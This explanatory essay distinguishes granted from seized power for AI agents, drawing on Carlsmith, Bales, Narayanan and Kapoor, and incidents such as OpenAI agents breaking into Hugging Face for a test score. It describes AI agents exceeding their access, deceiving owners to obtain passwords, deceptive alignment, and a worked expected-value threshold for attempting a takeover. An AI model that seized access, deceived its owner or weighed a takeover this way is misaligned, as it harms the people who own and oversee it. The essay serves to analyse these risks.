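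Both sides can be right, because they are describing different owners. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot on her own initiative, but she can't put the chatbot in charge of the hospital's drug supply. Individuals acting hastily can hand over only what they control. Whether to hand over the power grid is up to its operators, who would presumably decide more slowly.

Institutions aren't always slow, though. AI Futures expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt early, and these are the grantors with the most power to give. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large gap for this question. A defence ministry could give an AI system authority over weapons that no anonymous user could offer and that the system couldn't easily seize, and this might be legal.

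### A system that needs no permission

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the best-known defenders of the view that a sufficiently capable system would get what it needed whether or not anyone gave it. If they're right, the distinction between granted and seized power stops mattering, but for the opposite reason to the one in the collapse argument. In the collapse argument, people are so generous that the AI never has to take anything, whereas in Yudkowsky and Soares's view the AI is so capable that nobody's generosity or caution makes a difference.

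These two arguments lead to different policies, though people sometimes confuse them. If the danger is users who give models power too freely, keeping weights private might help. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies just as well to a closed model in a company's own data centre, so keeping the weights private wouldn't be nearly enough. Developers would have to either not build such a system or make sure it wouldn't try to harm anyone.

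The AI Futures Project takes a more moderate position. It thinks controls of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are valuable while AI remains close to human level, because they provide extra time. It expects them to fail once AI moves beyond that level, and explains why with a joke borrowed from the computer scientist James Mickens. A good password protects people from ordinary criminals, but does nothing against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, if Mossad is determined to get their data. Organisations that face such opponents care about loyalty as well as security. The CIA, for example, has to worry that some of its staff are Russian spies, however good its computer security is.

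Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to become much more capable than people using AI, and they write in their newsletter that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The Hugging Face incident makes the claim about control difficult to accept. They could fairly answer that OpenAI had controls in place and ran them badly. But if control works only for organisations more careful than OpenAI, it is harder than they suggest.

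The cases can't settle the larger disagreement because none of them involved a system far beyond human ability. Login pages stopped knaithe's agent, and Hugging Face noticed its intruders and locked out those that remained. A refusal backed by decent security still had some effect against the agents of 2026.

### What a takeover would require

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to set out what would have to be true for an AI system to choose to seize power on a large scale. The system would need to be able to make plans and carry them out. It would have to care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. A system that only wants to deliver a cup of coffee in the next five minutes would not be helped by a takeover that needs longer than that. Finally, the attempt would have to look better to the system than its best peaceful alternative.

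Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk mostly skip this last condition. They assume that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways, so it would have almost nothing to lose by trying. If success is less than certain, the choice is more complicated. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and peaceful cooperation at 60. It should try only if its chance of success is above 60%. If failure is worse than that, say −50 because its developer would retrain it, the threshold rises to about 73%:

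100p − 50(1 − p) > 60, so p > 110/150.

Security can therefore prevent an attempt to seize power as well as defeat one, by keeping p below the threshold. But each server, account or budget that people grant an AI raises the chance that an attempt will succeed, so a system that would have behaved well with less may try to seize more because the risk is now worth taking.

This reasoning applies only to a system that weighs its options roughly this way. OpenAI's agents, which attacked another company for a test score, may not have weighed them at all. An operator can also supply some of Carlsmith's conditions. ChaosGPT got its long-term goals from five lines of text, and anyone with an open-weight model can try to remove its inhibitions by fine-tuning. An operator would find it harder to supply the ability to carry out a takeover.

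Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what people would lose if AI systems did become very powerful. He borrows Carlsmith's broad definition of power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, which includes money. He then separates three kinds of loss:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't.
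- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humans no longer have any real influence over how civilisation develops.

Whether AI systems dominate people doesn't depend on how the systems got their power. A basketball coach has power over a team without dominating it, because the players agree to the arrangement and it serves their interests. But if a government put an AI system in charge of the police and then couldn't correct it, the system could end up dominating people even though it had seized no power. So the fact that somebody granted a power is not enough to make it legitimate.

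Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting that speculative. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. The argument that granted and seized power can no longer be told apart doesn't establish radical disempowerment either, since an AI with a laptop and a bank card is very far from disenfranchising humanity. But one of the reasons he lists for why some people think an AI seizure of power might succeed is that humans will already have handed these systems a great deal.

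### Whether loss of control is mainly a laboratory problem

People who agree that AI systems might escape human control disagree about how much open models add to the danger. Some researchers think loss of control is mainly a problem for the leading laboratories. The most capable models appear there first, so the most dangerous failures should too, while open models are still too weak to do the same damage. On this view, by the time open models catch up, companies and governments will have stronger AI under better control, which they can use to fix the flaws that a weaker rogue system would exploit and to outcompete that system for money and computers.

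Others reply that one careless operator is enough. Most research on control assumes that whoever runs an AI system wants to stay in charge of it, but the operator of an open model may not care, or may want the opposite. These critics also doubt that a warning from the laboratories would help much. A company might hide a failure, and there is no agreed standard for which failures are serious. Even if one company issued a warning, another might still publish its own weights. A model that seemed harmless on release may also become harmful years later, because users can fine-tune it or build a better harness for it.

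The Hugging Face incident supports parts of both views. The worst failure of control so far happened in a laboratory, with closed models, and OpenAI published a detailed account of it. But the argument for trusting the laboratories depends on their having control of their own systems, which OpenAI lacked.

Published weights are free, but the computers to run them cost money. A rogue system that tried to grow by running thousands of copies of itself would need a great deal of hardware, and the owners of that hardware could refuse to rent it out or notice that someone was using it. Stronger AI on the defenders' side would help against such a system. It would help much less against an operator who wanted one clear answer about making a weapon, since that takes hardly any computing power. So the first view is more convincing about systems that try to become powerful, and the second about a single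 act whose damage nobody can undo.

Defenders also have to receive the better AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that restricting models gains little time, because open models follow closed ones so closely, and that governments should focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. They are encouraged by the history of automated bug-finding tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. These tools have been better than humans at some of this work for years. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but the tools became standard for defenders, who know their own systems better.

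The essay acknowledges weak points. Attackers can adopt AI without the delays that slow, cautious organisations face. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds knocked major shopping sites and search engines offline before defences caught up. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are still poorly protected, and the American government has done little about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor open models partly because they spread power. But in their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they acknowledged the further risk that, if they are wrong about superintelligence, the same openness would make an uncontrollable system harder to contain.

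### When the owner has been deceived

Some kinds of access are hard to classify as granted or seized. Suppose an agent tells its owner that it needs the office administrator's password to fix a printer, and then uses the password to read the payroll. The owner typed the password willingly, and a log would show an approved request, but she agreed only to a printer repair. Nobody entitled to do so had agreed to let the agent read the payroll, so this is a seizure, as it would be if a human repairman had done it.

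It's different if the agent asks truthfully to read the payroll and the owner clicks yes without looking. That is still a grant, though a careless one, because if the payroll belongs to her, she is entitled to make bad decisions about who can read it.

The distinction is harder to draw when the agent tells no lies. Researchers use the term "deceptive alignment" for a system that behaves well during testing and changes once it has enough power. Such an agent might ask for each new permission, use it properly for a year, and only then turn on its owner. On the definitions used here, its access was granted for as long as it used that access for the agreed purpose, and the seizure began when it stopped. The owner could not have predicted this from the permissions alone. Knight First Amendment Institute's essay treats such deception as an engineering problem for developers to test for before and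 after release. It notes that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to help detect deception. With open weights, outside researchers can also look inside the model.

Ordinary security doesn't help much when an owner is deceived into granting access. It is more useful to limit what a single approval can grant, for example by requiring a second person to approve payroll access, or by using a password that expires once the printer works.

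### Grants that add up

Access can also grow without any deception. An owner might let an agent read her calendar in January, answer her mail in March and pay small bills in June. Each step is sensible if the last one went well, and each resource is hers. But most websites let people reset a forgotten password by email, so an agent that controls her mailbox can probably also get into her shopping accounts, her social media and perhaps her tax records. She is entitled to grant access to all of these, but she may never have thought about it.

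AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) extends this pattern to all of society. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The argument is that people will hand most decisions over to AI systems as the systems become better than people at making them, that the systems will also be able to use manipulation to gain control of decisions nobody meant to hand over, and that humans will eventually lose control of the future. The page quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines personal assistants taking on more and more responsibility until they effectively run large corporations.

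AI Impacts also gives the main objection, which is that people already own a lot of software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and it hasn't disempowered them. This is a fair point about calculators and route planners, but it's less reassuring about agents, which can ask for further access and act on it overnight.

Small grants of control can also add up across many owners. If ten million people each give an assistant control of their own phone, no single person has granted much, but if all the assistants run on the same model, a fault in that model could have an enormous combined effect. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data, and they see such concentration as a bigger problem than the accident itself. Open weights help a little, because different owners can alter their copies and run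 them on different hosts. But if most people don't alter the model, their agents will still share its faults, and its developer can't correct them all at once as it could with a closed model.

In a case like this, the four questions have unremarkable answers. The owners let the agents act, the devices were theirs, any owner could have switched one off, and nobody took anything. The distinction between granted and seized power doesn't capture the danger, since the owners granted all of the power.

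### An agent with its own money

The argument that granted and seized power can no longer be told apart is strongest when an agent earns its own money. Suppose an operator sets up an agent to do freelance programming and lets it keep what it earns. Customers willingly pay for its work. The agent rents a server from a willing company, then a second one. If a host turns it away, it goes to another. It started with a laptop and a bank card, and now it has things its operator couldn't have afforded, all acquired with the consent of people entitled to sell them.

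The agent still needs someone's name on the bank account. If the operator opened the account and can close it, the operator has granted the agent the use of that money. If the agent opened the account by pretending to be a person, it deceived the bank, which makes this a seizure too. Identity checks at banks and hosting companies matter because they are one of the few points at which an institution can notice that no person is behind an account.

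An agent could keep running after its operator dies, loses interest or forgets about it. As long as the payments went through, it could continue to serve customers and pay its own bills. No one would hold a mandate over it, so it would be autonomous in Ferreira's strict sense without having broken into any system.

Even a rich agent can buy only what people will sell. Many of the most dangerous things aren't for sale, or are regulated, as power companies are. An agent could buy stolen passwords from a criminal, but its access would still be seized, not granted, because the criminal has no right to sell them. Within the law, though, money turns one small grant into access to a very wide range of things, and every willing seller becomes a possible grantor.

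Some people find this prospect much less alarming than a violent takeover. If AI systems got rich by offering better work at lower prices, they would have wronged nobody in the usual sense. But if these systems ended up owning most things, humans could still lose the influence over civilisation that concerns Bales, having sold it a little at a time.

### What still depends on the distinction

Even with these mixed cases, it makes a practical difference whether an agent was given its access or had to take it.

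Whether access is granted or seized affects how capable a system must be to do harm. Ash was barely competent, but it could still ruin its owner's email setup because it had permission to change the settings. A weak model with a login to a hospital's records could do more damage to the hospital than a much stronger model without one. Seizing access requires the skill to get past whatever protects it, and that skill improved very quickly between ChaosGPT in 2023 and the Hugging Face attack. So harms that depend on granted access are already possible with almost any model, while those that depend on seized access become possible as models improve, wherever security doesn't keep up.

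The distinction between granted and seized power also affects which defence is useful. When an owner is about to give an agent too much access, it helps if she refuses or if the software grants less by default. A stronger password doesn't help, because she intends to enter it herself. Against an attacker like the Thai operator, the victim has to rely on its own security, because the attacker's refusal or the software's default limits can't be counted on.

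Responsibility also changes. Ferreira separates the mandate, which sets out what an agent may do for someone, from ownership, by which he means keeping the agent running and having the power to stop it. Different parties can hold the two, as when a company runs an agent for a customer. While a mandate is in force, the person it serves answers for what the agent does; otherwise, the current owner does.

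This is simple enough for most OpenClaw agents, because the same person fills both roles. OpenAI filled both at Hugging Face. The users who had left their logins exposed there were careless, but their carelessness doesn't make them responsible for the break-in, because they hadn't invited anyone in. An owner who deliberately gives her agent the same login, by contrast, has chosen to give it access.

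Making people answer for their systems can change how they behave. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, where the company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Accountability worked there because everyone could see whose car it was. An open-weight agent that copies itself onto strangers' computers may have no owner in Ferreira's sense, because nobody can stop all the copies. The person who released it is still to blame, but nobody can hold them accountable without finding them.
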